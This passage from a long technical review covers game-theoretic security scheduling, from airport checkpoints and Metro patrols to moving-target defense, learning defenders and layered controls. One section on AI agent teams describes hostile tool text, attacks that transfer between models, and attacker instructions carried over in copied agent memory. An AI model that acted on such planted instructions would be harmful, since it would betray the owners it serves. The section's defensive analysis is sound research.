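ARMOR's designers assumed a perfect best response, which predicts that every attacker of a given type picks the same best target. PROTECT's designers assumed that people make mistakes, and make costly ones less often than cheap ones. This model is called quantal response. If target i is worth Uᵢ to the attacker, the probability of an attack on it is

P(i) = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

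When λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random. As λ grows, the choice approaches a best response. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chose nearly at random, and one with λ = 4 nearly always chose the best target. An and colleagues considered all values between these plausible and planned for λ = 1.5, which gave the best average result across the range.

The assumption can change the best plan considerably. These are the leader's payoffs in the two-by-two game against a perfect follower and against a noisy one with λ = 1.5:

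| How often the leader plays top | Perfect follower | Noisy follower |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.00 | 2.91 |
| 1/4 of the time | 3.25 | 2.98 |
| 1/2 of the time | 3.50 | 2.86 |
| 2/3 of the time | 3.67 | 2.67 |

Of the four plans, the one that works best against a perfect follower works worst against a follower who makes mistakes. It makes the follower indifferent between left and right, so one who makes mistakes is equally likely to choose either.

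Limited observation can also lead attackers to pick the wrong road, even if they choose perfectly given what they believe. ARMOR assumes that attackers know the exact odds, but a real attacker has to estimate them by watching. If a road is covered 30% of the time, an estimate based on 25 days of watching has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the attacker could easily confuse that road with one covered 40% of the time. After 100 days, the standard error is still nearly five points.

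An and colleagues cite experiments by Yang and others in which quantal response predicted people's choices in security games better than competing models did. That is a good reason to use it for predicting people, but a weaker one for relying on it for protection, because a plan that exploits mistakes can lose more when the attacker doesn't make them. In the bill-paying team, for example, always cutting the planner's edge loses 30% against an attacker who picks a route by tossing a coin, which is less than the random plan's 36%. But it loses 60% against an attacker who knows about the fixed cut.

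In a zero-sum game, the owner can avoid the dispute by choosing the plan with the best worst case. That plan guarantees the same minimum whatever the attacker knows and however well the attacker chooses. The owner then needs an attacker model only to try to do better than that minimum. In games that aren't zero-sum, such as ARMOR's, the best commitment also depends on the attacker's payoffs, and misjudging those can do as much harm as misjudging the attacker's skill.

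*Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary* (Mai, Bose and colleagues, 2023) extends quantal response to routes through a network. At each point, the attacker favors better next steps but sometimes takes a worse one. Under certain conditions, this is equivalent to choosing a whole route with probability proportional to exp(U/μ), where U is the sum of the payoffs along the route and μ sets the amount of noise in the choice. As μ approaches zero, the attacker always takes the best route.

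Suppose the attacker in the three-route agent network chooses this way, with each route's U equal to minus its length. If μ = 1, the attacker takes the planner's route 42% of the time, the reviewer's 32% and the bookkeeper's 26%. If the owner then cuts the planner's route, the attacker sometimes takes the bookkeeper's by mistake, and succeeds about 55% of the time instead of the 60% it would get by always taking the reviewer's. If μ = 0.1, the attacker takes the planner's route 94% of the time when all three are open, and the reviewer's 86% of the time after the cut.

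A large network has too many routes to add up their probabilities one by one. Mai and colleagues instead compute the total by working through the network point by point, and then improve the defense in small steps. This is fast but can miss the best plan. They also show that the method does find the best plan in a simpler version of the problem, where the attacker can cross only one of the protected points.

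These models of noise describe the mistakes people make. An attacker who uses software to test thousands of routes has less reason to make the same mistakes, so assuming a low λ would be risky for an agent network.

### Simulations and laboratory games

The weakest evidence for these systems comes from simulations that assume the same payoffs and attacker behavior as the schedule they test. In one such comparison, Jain and colleagues found that three dog teams scheduled by game theory scored 1.11 on average, while six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability scored −1.47. If the payoffs are right, weighting the terminals by value matters a great deal, but the simulation can't test whether they are right or whether real attackers behave as the model assumes.

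Changing the inputs makes such a test more informative. Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack and found that the strategies stayed the same for one and three checkpoints and changed only slightly for two. An and colleagues let the actual coverage of each target differ from the plan by up to 20 percentage points, as happens when a crew is called away. PROTECT's plan then did better than the one designed for a perfect attacker at every noise level they tried. The plan for a perfect attacker leaves several targets equally attractive, so a lapse in coverage at any one of them creates a weak point.

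Jain and colleagues also simulated an attacker who watched the checkpoints for up to 100 days to learn patterns in their sequence. They compared ARMOR's schedule with a simple rotation and with a random schedule that never used the same road two days running, a pattern they had found in the old police schedules. ARMOR's schedule had the highest average payoff. An attacker who learns the no-repeat rule knows that a road with a checkpoint today won't have one tomorrow. A test wouldn't reveal this weakness if the simulated attacker picked roads without watching first.

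Laboratory games replace the simulated attacker with people. In an experiment described by Taylor and colleagues, paid volunteers played pirates-and-treasure, a game modeled on an attack on an airport terminal. The researchers varied the payoffs and how much players could see of the defense, from nothing to the exact odds. ARMOR's schedules beat equal odds in every condition, often by a wide margin. Newer strategies that exploited players' mistakes did even better against some players. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the players adapted to the defense, but volunteers playing for small stakes may choose differently from someone who has planned an attack for months.

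### Before and after

The Coast Guard had a team of mock attackers assess Boston's patrols before and after PROTECT. The team adopted the known skills, resources and intentions of a terrorist group, and judged that deterrence had improved. An and colleagues don't report how large the improvement was.

The patrol records are more concrete. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and dropped on another, and the more valuable areas did not consistently get more visits. Afterwards, the weekly dip disappeared and the more valuable areas got more visits all week. This confirms that the boats became less predictable, but not that attacks became less likely to succeed. Crews also reported more illicit activity in the port, with no increase in resources. But they had received better patrol guidance at about the same time, which could explain some of the difference.

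Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport detected four drug offenses in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year, or about nine times as many per month. However, a larger budget had let the police move from one checkpoint a day to several, and Jain and colleagues caution against concluding much from the figures. The experts had also estimated payoffs for a different kind of attacker than people carrying drugs.

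### The Los Angeles Metro trial

Fare evasion is common enough to measure. In this model, the Metro has no reliable barrier against it, so a rider weighs the $1.50 ticket price against the chance of a fine. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012), an early system for scheduling inspections, treated a very large number of riders as possible evaders and deliberately simplified its patrols so that officers could carry them out.

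An officer who stops to write a ticket misses the next train, and the rest of a fixed schedule no longer applies. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, replaced the fixed schedule with a rule that gives the probability of each next move for every station and time, so a phone app can produce a new schedule after a delay. In simulations with riders who knew how often they would be checked, fare evasion rose from 11.2% to 74.3% as the chance of a delay rose from zero to 5% if officers abandoned the schedule after an interruption. With the new rule, evasion barely changed.

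They then ran a field trial with the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department on 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Two officers patrolled the 22 stations of the Blue Line for up to two hours a day. The officers followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and, on the other ten, schedules that gave every available move the same probability. Nobody told them which type they were following. They could leave either type of schedule if they thought another place would be more productive, and then continue from there. They did this on eight of the ten days with equal-probability schedules, and never with the game-theoretic ones.

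*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reports an average of 15.52 warnings, citations and arrests per 30 minutes for the game-theoretic schedules and 9.55 for the others, a statistically significant difference. This is the best evidence so far that such a schedule can outperform a simple random one with real officers and offenders, even when the officers are free to improve the random one. But the sample is small, and half-hour periods from the same patrol may resemble each other.

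The trial did not test how riders adapt. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that 21 days of short patrols gave riders too little time to learn the odds. The riders were therefore close to what security testers call a static attacker. Because the game was zero-sum, the schedule still has a guaranteed minimum against riders who do learn, provided the model is accurate. That guarantee is a mathematical result that the trial did not check.

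The number of people caught is also an awkward measure of success. A schedule that sends officers where evaders already travel will catch many of them at first, but fewer each month if people respond by buying tickets. A longer trial would therefore need to measure how many riders travel without a ticket, including on trains that officers don't patrol.

The same group compared game-theoretic and human schedules in a counter-terrorism exercise with 80 officers at ten stations. Observers rated security on 12 questions, and the game-theoretic schedules scored higher on 11. The human schedules were all used first, so the officers may have been more practiced when they followed the game-theoretic ones. No one played the attacker, and the ratings measure how secure the stations seemed.

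### Attacks that never come, and attacks that keep coming

When attacks are rare, a long period without one is weak evidence that a defense works. Suppose an airport with no effective defense would face one attempt every 20 years on average. It would have a 78% chance of getting through five years without one. A defense that halved the number of attempts would raise this to 88%, so five years without an attempt are nearly as likely without the defense as with it.

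Measuring deterrence means counting attacks that people decided not to make, which Taylor and colleagues consider generally impossible. Switching a defense on and off to test it would put people at risk. Jain and colleagues add that the results would be wrong, because attackers who watch for months would respond to the mixture of schedules instead of to either one. Taylor and colleagues also cite a warning by Bier and others that models that assume attackers don't adapt may overstate how much a policy protects, because they leave out ways attackers could get around it.

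Poaching offers far more data. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) plans patrols for rangers who search parks for snares and other signs of poachers. Because poachers return repeatedly, researchers can compare predictions with what the rangers find and update the model of the attacker. They could learn much more about an adaptive opponent from such a long record than from 21 days of patrols on a train line.

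But rangers find snares only where they look. Suppose poachers set 100 snares a year, 80 of them in the area that rangers patrol, and the rangers find 40% of those, or 32. If the poachers then move half of the 80 elsewhere, the rangers find only 16. In the patrol records, poaching would appear to have halved, although the park still has 100 snares. To detect the move, rangers would have to spend some of their time in places chosen at random, including ones where the model predicts few snares.

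## Moving-target defense: changing the configuration on a schedule

Unlike a patrol schedule, which varies where the protection goes, a moving-target defense changes the protected system's configuration over time so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. A company might run its website on one database today and another tomorrow, because an exploit written for the first usually fails against the second. This is still a security game, but each change of configuration now uses some of the defender's resources.

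### A website with four versions

In *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) built a web application that can run in PHP or Python and keep its data in MySQL or PostgreSQL, which gives four configurations. Few companies would write the same application four times, so the researchers also built software that converts one version into another. In each period, the defender picks a configuration at random. As in ARMOR's model, the attacker knows the probability of each configuration but not which one was picked.

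The defender expects three types of attacker:

| Type | Skills, out of 10 | Probability | Usable exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | PHP 4, MySQL 4 | 15% | 34 |
| Database specialist | MySQL 10, PostgreSQL 8 | 35% | 269 |
| Mainstream hacker | Python 4, PHP 6, MySQL 5 | 50% | 48 |

The exploits come from the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws with scores for each. An attacker type can use an exploit if it knows the affected technology and has enough skill. The defender loses the exploit's impact score, which goes up to 10. The attacker gains a score that also reflects how easy the exploit is to use, so the game isn't zero-sum. Any type can also choose not to attack.

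The program that finds the best odds extends DOBSS, the solver behind ARMOR. It starts with the defender's expected payoff and subtracts

α Σᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

where xᵢ is the probability of running configuration i and Kᵢⱼ is the cost of moving from i to j. If each period's draw is independent, xᵢxⱼ is the probability of running i now and j next, so the double sum is the average switching cost per period. The weight α sets how much that cost matters compared with security. The system's administrators put the cost at 2 for changing the language, 5 or 6 for changing the database, and 9 or 10 for changing both.

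Choosing among all four configurations with equal probability gave the defender a payoff of −5 from attacks, while the optimized plan gave −3.25. The optimized plan uses only the two PostgreSQL configurations, each half the time. These differ only in language, so the plan's average switching cost, calculated from the cost table, is 1 per period, compared with 4.25 for the uniform plan.

This comparison is between two ways of switching, so it doesn't show how much better switching is than keeping one configuration. An exploit for PostgreSQL itself also works against both PostgreSQL configurations, so changing the language doesn't stop a database specialist who has one.

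To check that the program responds to switching costs, Sengupta and colleagues raised the cost of changing language on PostgreSQL from 2 to 10. Once α reached 0.4, the program returned the uniform plan. But under the exact formula, the uniform plan has a worse payoff (−5 instead of −3.25) and a higher average switching cost (5.25 instead of 5). The solver approximates the products xᵢxⱼ because it can't handle them directly, and the approximation evidently led to the wrong plan. When α was close to 2, the program returned a plan that alternates at random between the two MySQL configurations, which are the least secure but cost only 2 to switch between.

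The researchers also tested how the plans perform when the defender misjudges how common each type of attacker is. They changed each probability by up to 100%, up or down, and compared the plans' losses with those of the best plan for the true mix. On average, the optimized plan lost about 6% more than the best plan, and the uniform plan lost 88% more. Only mistakes about beginners hurt the optimized plan, but underestimating how common they are could raise its loss by up to 235%.

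Defenders can also repair flaws instead of moving away from them. The program took about three minutes to find the best single flaw to fix, but seven hours to find the best pair, because it had to solve the game again for every pair among 287 flaws. In smaller examples, the best pair did not always include the best single flaw, so picking the top two from a ranked list can miss the best pair, as it can when cutting edges.

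### Two configurations and one price

Suppose a system can run in configuration A or B, and each requires a different exploit. The defender loses 10 if an attack succeeds under A and 6 if it succeeds under B. The attacker prepares one exploit per period.

A tester who has only the A exploit will give B a perfect score. But an attacker who observes that the system always runs B will write the B exploit. The defender then loses 6 in every period, so the evaluation gap is the full 6.

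If the defender runs A with probability p, the A exploit does 10p damage on average and the B exploit does 6(1 − p). As with the three routes through the agent network, the worst-case average damage is lowest when the attacker's options are equally damaging. That happens at p = 3/8, where both exploits do 3.75 damage on average.

With independent draws, the configuration changes whenever B follows A or A follows B, which happens in 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/32 of periods. Randomizing reduces attack losses by 6 − 3.75 = 2.25 per period, so it lowers the total loss only if each switch adds less than 2.25 ÷ (15/32) = 4.8. Running A less often doesn't change this limit. If A runs with probability p of at most 3/8 and each switch adds a loss of s, the total loss per period is (1 − p)(6 + 2ps), which is always lowest at either p = 0 or p = 3/8.

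A defender might try to save money by switching less often while keeping the same shares of A and B. For example, if the system stays in A with probability 11/16 and in B with probability 13/16, it still runs A for 3/8 of the time in the long run but switches half as often. The table compares this schedule with three others, leaving out the switching costs.

| Schedule | Periods with a switch | Test with the A exploit only | Attacker who knows the shares | Attacker who also knows the schedule and the last configuration |
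|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Independent draws, A 3/8 of the time | 47% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Same shares, half the switches | 23% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 5.63 |
| Strict alternation | 100% | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Slower switching makes the next configuration easier to guess, because it is usually the same as the last one. An attacker who knows this uses the exploit that matches the last configuration, which succeeds 11/16 of the time after A and 13/16 of the time after B, for an average loss of 5.63. A test that uses only the long-run shares of A and B would miss this effect. Each switch avoided this way adds 8 to the attack losses, so slower switching would be worthwhile only if the switch itself caused a loss of more than 8. At that point, the defender would do better to stay in B permanently.

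Strict alternation is even worse because the attacker always knows what comes next, although the configuration changes every period. Sengupta and colleagues mention an earlier proposal that draws configurations uniformly but never uses the same one twice in a row. With two configurations, that rule produces strict alternation. The old checkpoint schedule at Los Angeles airport had a similar flaw.

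As with random cuts, the draw has to stay secret. If the attacker sees the current configuration before choosing an exploit, the defender's average loss under the random plan is 3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 6 = 7.5, more than the 6 lost by always running B.

### Choosing the next configuration and the length of stay

In the 2016 model, the odds of choosing each configuration next are the same whatever the system is running now. In *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020), these odds depend on the current configuration but not on earlier ones. This is called a Markov schedule. The defender also chooses how long to keep each configuration.

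From configuration i, the system moves to j with probability pᵢⱼ, and the next period lasts for a time τᵢ. An exploit takes a random time ξⱼ to work, so a short stay may end before the attacker gets in. For one type of attacker, the expected cost of the period is

Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · E[max(τᵢ − ξⱼ, 0)] · Cⱼ + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ mᵢⱼ

where Cⱼ is the loss per unit of time while the attacker controls configuration j and mᵢⱼ is the cost of moving there. The defender minimizes total cost divided by total time. The attacker knows the schedule and the previous configuration, and therefore also knows when the current period will end.

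Li and colleagues solve this by value iteration. They start with a guess about how much the defender loses in the long run from being in each configuration. They use that guess to find the best odds and length of stay for each configuration, assuming the attacker responds as well as possible. This gives a better guess, and they repeat the process until the results settle.

Very short and very long stays in a configuration both lead to high losses. Suppose the attacker has the right exploit for the current configuration, and the time it takes to work is exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. The defender loses 10 units per hour while the system is compromised, and 2 units each time a stay ends.

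| Length of stay | Time under the attacker's control | Attack loss per hour | Cost of changes per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 21% | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 1 hour | 37% | 3.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 2 hours | 57% | 5.7 | 1.0 | 6.7 |

This calculation assumes the attacker must start over each period. Li and colleagues assume this too, even when the configuration doesn't change, because the defender spends resources to update the system and regain control. Some of the benefit of short periods therefore comes from cleaning the system regularly, which a defender could do without changing the configuration.

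Their experiments used the same four web configurations, including the higher cost for changing language on PostgreSQL, and added 2 for the update. When each configuration stayed in place for a fixed time and attacks worked instantly, the defender's costs were substantially lower under the Markov schedule than under the 2016 model or uniform switching as the weight on switching costs rose. When that weight was low, the Markov schedule was almost the same as the 2016 model's.

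The Markov schedule has a clear advantage when the switching cost depends on the current configuration. Moving directly from PHP with MySQL to Python with PostgreSQL has a switching cost of 12. When switching costs had a high weight, the best schedule went through Python with MySQL, for a total of 4 + 7 = 11. A plan that picks the next configuration with the same odds regardless of the current one can't specify such a route.

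Over much of the range, though, the best Markov schedule moved the system to PHP with PostgreSQL and kept it there. The 2016 model also allows a fixed configuration, so an exact solver should have found one with the same long-run average cost. Some of the measured gap therefore comes from the 2016 program's approximation. The 2016 model's estimated cost also did not change when Li and colleagues changed the cost of updates, a fault they attribute to the same approximation.

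Letting the defender choose how long to keep each configuration lowered the cost of all three methods, and helped the two simpler ones most. Short stays worked best when the weight on switching costs was low. Once that weight passed 0.3, all three methods set the stay to 2.6 time units, the longest allowed, so the defender might have gained from staying even longer.

*Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense* (Li and Zheng, 2019) tested an earlier version on simulated systems with 5 to 30 configurations. Costs fell as the number of configurations grew, and fell fastest with the Markov schedule. But when all the moves had similar costs, independent draws that made every configuration equally attractive to the attacker did nearly as well. The two-configuration example is an extreme case. Every switch has the same cost, so a Markov schedule can't improve on independent draws when that cost is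 below 4.8, or on staying in B when it is above 4.8.

### Defenders who learn the odds

The methods described so far assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants and which exploits exist. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023) drops both assumptions. Its method, FPL-MTD, learns only from the defender's losses.

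FPL-MTD keeps an estimate of the average payoff from each configuration. In each round, it subtracts a random amount from every estimate, subtracts the cost of switching from the current configuration, and picks the configuration with the highest result. In 0.7% of rounds, it instead picks a configuration at random, so that it keeps collecting data on all of them. The defender observes a payoff only for the configuration in use, so rarely used configurations would otherwise count for too little. FPL-MTD corrects for this by dividing each observed payoff by the estimated probability of having chosen that configuration.

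A second method, FPL-MaxMin, is for defenders who know the system's flaws and can see which one each attacker tries. It rates a configuration by its most damaging flaw for each type of attacker, which makes it more cautious.

Researchers usually judge learning methods by regret, the difference between the learner's total loss and the loss from the best single configuration in hindsight. Ordinary regret replays the recorded attacks against that configuration, so it has the same weakness as a static test. If the system ran A for a long time and the attacker kept using the A exploit, B would appear to have lost nothing. Policy regret instead uses the attacks that would have followed if B had been running all along. Viswanathan and colleagues cite a proof that, against an attacker who remembers earlier rounds, no method can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.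 A learner's average policy regret per round may therefore never shrink to zero.

With no useful guarantee to compare, they ran simulations against several kinds of attacker, including one who responded to the defender's past frequencies, one who was also learning, and one who chose at random. On the four web configurations, no defense was best against all of them. The fixed odds from the 2016 model did badly because they produced about 500 switches in 1,000 rounds, as expected from independent draws between two equally likely configurations. On 20 larger simulated systems, with 10 to 20 configurations each, both learning methods performed about as well as the fixed odds, even though the fixed odds used full knowledge of the attackers' payoffs.

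None of these attackers used knowledge of the learning rule itself. Suppose the defender in the two-configuration example always runs the configuration with the smaller total loss so far. An attacker who knows this rule and can add up the same losses can predict the next configuration every time. The system ends up running A for 3/8 of the time, which is the right share, but it loses 7.5 per period instead of 3.75. FPL-MTD adds random amounts to its estimates partly to avoid being this predictable.

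Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025), in *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, studied an attacker who knows a more sophisticated learning rule. Their defender chooses which of three connected assets to guard, not which configuration to run, but the way the attacker exploits the learning could apply to both. The defender uses Q-learning, which keeps a score q for each action in each situation and updates it after every step:

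q ← 0.95q + 0.05(r + 0.95 max q′)

Here r is the reward just received and max q′ is the best score available in the next situation. The defender then chooses an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen.

An attacker that knows the defender's rule and sees every action and reward can calculate all of the defender's scores and predict its behavior. It can then plan several steps ahead, choosing attacks partly for how they will change the scores. In the experiments, this attacker gained more than one that used Q-learning without knowing the rule. Planning ahead also worked better than using the same knowledge only to maximize immediate gain, so the attacker benefited from steering the defender as well as predicting it.

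When the defender chose more randomly, the informed attacker's advantage over the ordinary one shrank, but the informed attacker's own gains rose because the defender guarded the wrong assets more often. The evaluation gap can shrink while the defender's loss grows, so testers should report the loss to the strongest attacker alongside the gap.

Real attackers would rarely have such complete information, and the network had only three assets. But an attacker can sometimes influence a defense with much less information. Sengupta and colleagues warn that if a system switches whenever it detects a probe, an attacker could use probes to push it toward the configurations that are easiest to exploit.

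### Varied plans on a power grid

Research on electric grids allows a direct comparison between static and adaptive tests of moving-target defense. An attacker who knows a grid's electrical properties can falsify meter readings but keep them consistent with one another, so that software looking for bad data doesn't detect them. To expose such attacks, the operator can use devices on some power lines to change the lines' reactance, which affects how power flows. False readings based on the old values are then no longer consistent.

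Most methods calculate one best plan for each set of operating conditions, so similar conditions tend to produce similar plans. In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, Xiao and Weng (2026) trained a generative model to propose five different plans. For training data, they ran an existing optimization method many times from random starting points and kept 100 good plans for each of 1,000 sets of conditions. The model gives more weight to plans that expose attacks well and add little to the cost of running the grid.

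In the static test, the attacker used the grid's properties from before the change. On a standard test grid with 118 connection points, the new method detected 98.54% of attacks and the existing optimization method detected 95.69%, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. On a grid with 300 connection points, the rates were 97.26% and 94.12%. By these figures, both methods look very effective and perform similarly.

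For the adaptive test, Xiao and Weng gave the attacker past readings from the defended grid, which it used to train a neural network to produce false readings that looked normal. Detection fell as the attacker collected more data, and it fell fastest with the single optimized plan. Always using the highest-rated of the five new plans slowed the decline, and choosing among the five at random slowed it much more. An operator who relied on a static test would probably choose the wrong strategy, because a static test gives no reason to prefer a random plan over the highest-rated one.

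Having several plans also helped when some devices were unavailable. With about 20% of devices out of use, at least one of the five plans still worked in about 80% of operating conditions, while the single plan worked in roughly 25%.

The attacker in this test learned from all the readings together. A more capable one might notice that the same few plans recur, identify which is in use, and prepare false readings for each. Xiao and Weng leave such attackers to future work.

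### Changing the configuration of an agent team

Teams of AI agents have many parts that an owner could change on a schedule, such as the model behind each agent, the wording of its instructions, its tools and the routes that messages take. In their survey of 274 papers on agent security, Shahriar and colleagues mention one defense of this kind, polymorphic prompts, which change form to obscure an agent's internal instructions. They report comparatively little work on defending teams of agents. Of the 25 papers they found that measure agents' weaknesses, 14 test what happens when a tool returns hostile text, and none tests messages between agents. An owner who wanted to rotate a team's message routes would therefore have few results to rely on and no standard test to use.

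Before paying for two models, an owner should first test whether attacks on one also succeed against the other, including attacks written to work on both. Suppose the payment agent in the bill-paying team switches at random between two models, and a successful attack causes a loss of 10 with one and 6 with the other. If each model needs a differently worded attack, the best odds limit the average loss to 3.75. If the same wording works on both, the average loss at those same odds is 7.5, and the owner would do better to use only the second model. This is a realistic worry, since CAISI found that some attacks developed against one model also worked widely on others.

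Switching also causes different problems for agents. A new payment agent that takes over halfway through a task may have no record of which invoices the old one has already paid. If the owner copies over the old agent's memory, the copy may include the attacker's instructions. Waiting until a task ends to switch avoids part of this problem, but the attacker then faces the same configuration for the whole task. Rotating agents or routes could make a team unstable even when nobody is attacking it, so tests of the defense need to include ordinary work.

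AI agents might also make moving-target defense easier to run on other systems. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) lists four reasons why few organizations use it. The changes have to happen faster than attackers can adapt, often within seconds, which is too fast for human staff. Few people have the necessary expertise. A scheme designed for one system rarely suits another. Nobody has a practical general method for deciding what to change, how often and at what cost. The paper argues that AI agents could study a system, write varied versions of it and schedule the changes.

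The argument is plausible for producing versions, a task for which Sengupta and colleagues had to build special software. But the paper doesn't test it, and also predicts that AI agents will make exploits easier to write. If attackers need less time to prepare an exploit, the defender has to switch configurations more often to get the same protection, which adds overhead.

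## Two 2026 studies of attackers who change route

An attacker who meets resistance on one route can try another during the same attack. Two studies published in 2026 measured how much a defender can lose by planning for an attacker who does this poorly. Each study compared a weaker and a stronger attacker. Both attackers changed route after a failure, but the stronger one chose the next route better and often did far more damage.

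### Controls that harden after each failure

*Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) models an intruder who wants to reach the system that manages a company's user accounts. The intruder can get there through the email service, the personnel system or a data platform. Each service has a chain of controls, such as a firewall, a password prompt and a virus scanner. The intruder needs to get through only one chain, but has to pass its controls in order.

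The controls change as the intruder attacks them. Let pₑ(k) be the probability that an attempt on control e succeeds after k failures. For a password prompt that gets stricter with every wrong guess, this probability falls as k rises. After a set number of failures, the control locks the intruder out permanently.

Each attempt on control e takes a time ℓₑ, which the defender chooses. Long delays slow down staff as well as intruders, so all the delays together have to add up to a fixed total, which Ling and colleagues set to 1. An attack that succeeds at time T is worth

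e^(−λT)

to the attacker, where λ is the discount rate, and an attack that never succeeds is worth nothing. This reward can also be read as a probability. If the defender detects and stops attacks at random times, at an average rate λ, then e^(−λT) is the chance that an attack is still running at time T. The attacker's average reward is then the chance of succeeding before detection.

The paper's simplest example has two chains with one control each. An attacker breaks the first chain's control with probability 0.8 on the first attempt and 0.6 on the second. The second chain's control allows only one attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.7. The attacker's best plan is to start with the first chain. If that attempt fails, the attacker pivots to the second chain, where the odds are now better, and returns to the first only if that fails too. Pivoting gives the attacker a 94% chance of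 success within two attempts, compared with 92% for staying on the first chain.

### What the Gittins index measures

In that example, it works for the attacker to try the control it is most likely to get past, because one success ends the attack. This may fail in a longer chain, where an easy control may lead to a hard one.

In an invented example, each attempt carries a 10% chance that the defender stops the attack before the attempt can succeed, and each control allows one attempt. If not stopped, the attacker has a 0.9 chance of getting through the first control on chain A, 0.3 for the second, and 0.5 for the only control on chain B. A greedy attacker, who always makes the attempt most likely to succeed next, begins with chain A. After getting through the first control, this attacker switches to chain B because 0.5 is higher than 0.3. The step on chain A has so far brought a risk of detection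 but no benefit. The greedy attacker succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 55% for one who starts with chain B and turns to chain A only if B fails.

The Gittins index, which Gittins described in a 1979 paper, gives the best order. It comes from the study of multi-armed bandits, problems in which a gambler chooses between slot machines whose odds change as they are played. A chain's index is the smallest guaranteed reward γ that the attacker would immediately accept for abandoning the chain, if the offer stayed open as long as the attack did. If the offer were smaller, the attacker would try the chain first and take the offer only after failing.

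For chain B, the attacker is indifferent when accepting the offer now is worth as much as making one attempt and accepting it after a failure:

γ = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5γ), so γ ≈ 0.82

For chain A, the attempt on the first control leads either to an attempt on the second or back to the offer:

γ = 0.9 × [0.9 × 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7γ) + 0.1γ], so γ ≈ 0.55

Chain B has the higher index, so the attacker should start there, even though chain A has the easier first control. Ling and colleagues define the index as the expected discounted reward divided by the expected discounted time, under the best rule for when to stop. Their definition gives different numbers but ranks the chains in the same order.

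Gittins proved that always working on the chain with the highest index is optimal. Each chain's index depends only on that chain, which greatly reduces the calculation. Eight chains of three controls, with up to four failures on each control, have about 2.6 billion combinations of positions, but the index method requires only 15 numbers per chain, or 120 in all. Ling and colleagues ran their method on 100 chains without difficulty.

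### How the defender sets the delays

The defender wants delays that leave the best attacker with as little as possible:

min over ℓ [ max over π of E(e^(−λT)) ], with Σ ℓₑ = 1

Here π is the attacker's complete plan, including what to do after each failure. For any fixed plan, the attacker's expected reward is a convex function of the delays, curving upward like a bowl. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, so the defender can reduce it in small steps without getting stuck before reaching its lowest value.

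Ling and colleagues use a method called regret matching:

1. Start with the same delay on every control.
2. Use the Gittins index to find the attacker's best plan against the current delays.
3. Calculate how much the attacker's reward would fall if each control had slightly more delay.
4. Keep a running score for each control. Raise it if extra delay there would have helped more than the current mix does, and lower it if it would have helped less.
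5. Divide the total delay among the controls with positive scores, in proportion to those scores, and go back to step 2.

After 2,000 rounds, the defender uses the average of all the delays tried. Running ten times as many rounds brought no real improvement. Computing step 3 exactly took 6 to 20 seconds in total, while estimating it from simulated attacks took about 10 to 15 minutes.

This defense needs no secrecy, unlike the random cuts in the bill-paying team. The attacker in the model knows every delay and every probability. The defender can divide delays as finely as they like, whereas an edge is either cut or open. Because the reward is convex, a fixed delay is at least as good as a random one with the same average.

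In an earlier version of Ling and colleagues' *How Deep Is Your Defense-in-Depth?*, the method assigned most of the delay to the controls at the front of the chains, which an attacker has to pass first. In rare cases, it put stronger controls at the end.

### A defense built to fool a greedy attacker

A defender might plan for a greedy attacker because the best attacker takes some effort to compute. Ling and colleagues prove that for any factor, however large, there is a network where the delays that work best against a greedy attacker let the best attacker gain that many times more than if the defender had planned for the best attacker.

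The earlier version gives an example with ten chains, nine of which are dead ends. Each dead end starts with a control that allows two attempts and fails slightly more than half the time, but nobody can get through the control behind it. The tenth chain has a single control, which allows one attempt and fails half the time. A greedy attacker tries all nine dead ends first because their first controls look slightly easier.

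A defender who expects this can waste the attacker's time by spreading the delay almost equally over the ten front controls. With a discount rate of 2, the attacker's chances of success before detection are:

| Where the defender puts the delay | Greedy attacker | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Equally on all ten front controls | 3% | 41% |
| Entirely on the tenth chain | 7% | 7% |

When the delays are spread out, the best attacker ignores the dead ends and meets only a tenth of the total delay. Testing with the greedy attacker therefore makes the worse defense look better. With a discount rate of 10, the best attacker succeeds 18% of the time against the spread-out delays and 0.002% of the time against the concentrated ones, a ratio of more than 8,000.

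Planning for a simple attacker is safe when the simple attacker's plan is already optimal. This happens in two cases where every chain has just one control. If failures make controls easier, as when an intruder works through a fixed list of possibilities, the best attacker picks the right chain and never leaves it. If failures make controls harder and all attempts take the same time, the best attacker always makes the attempt most likely to succeed. (Ling and colleagues' theorem omits the condition about time, but the result needs it. A 60% chance isn't better than a 50% chance if it takes nine times as long.)

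### Expected and actual losses

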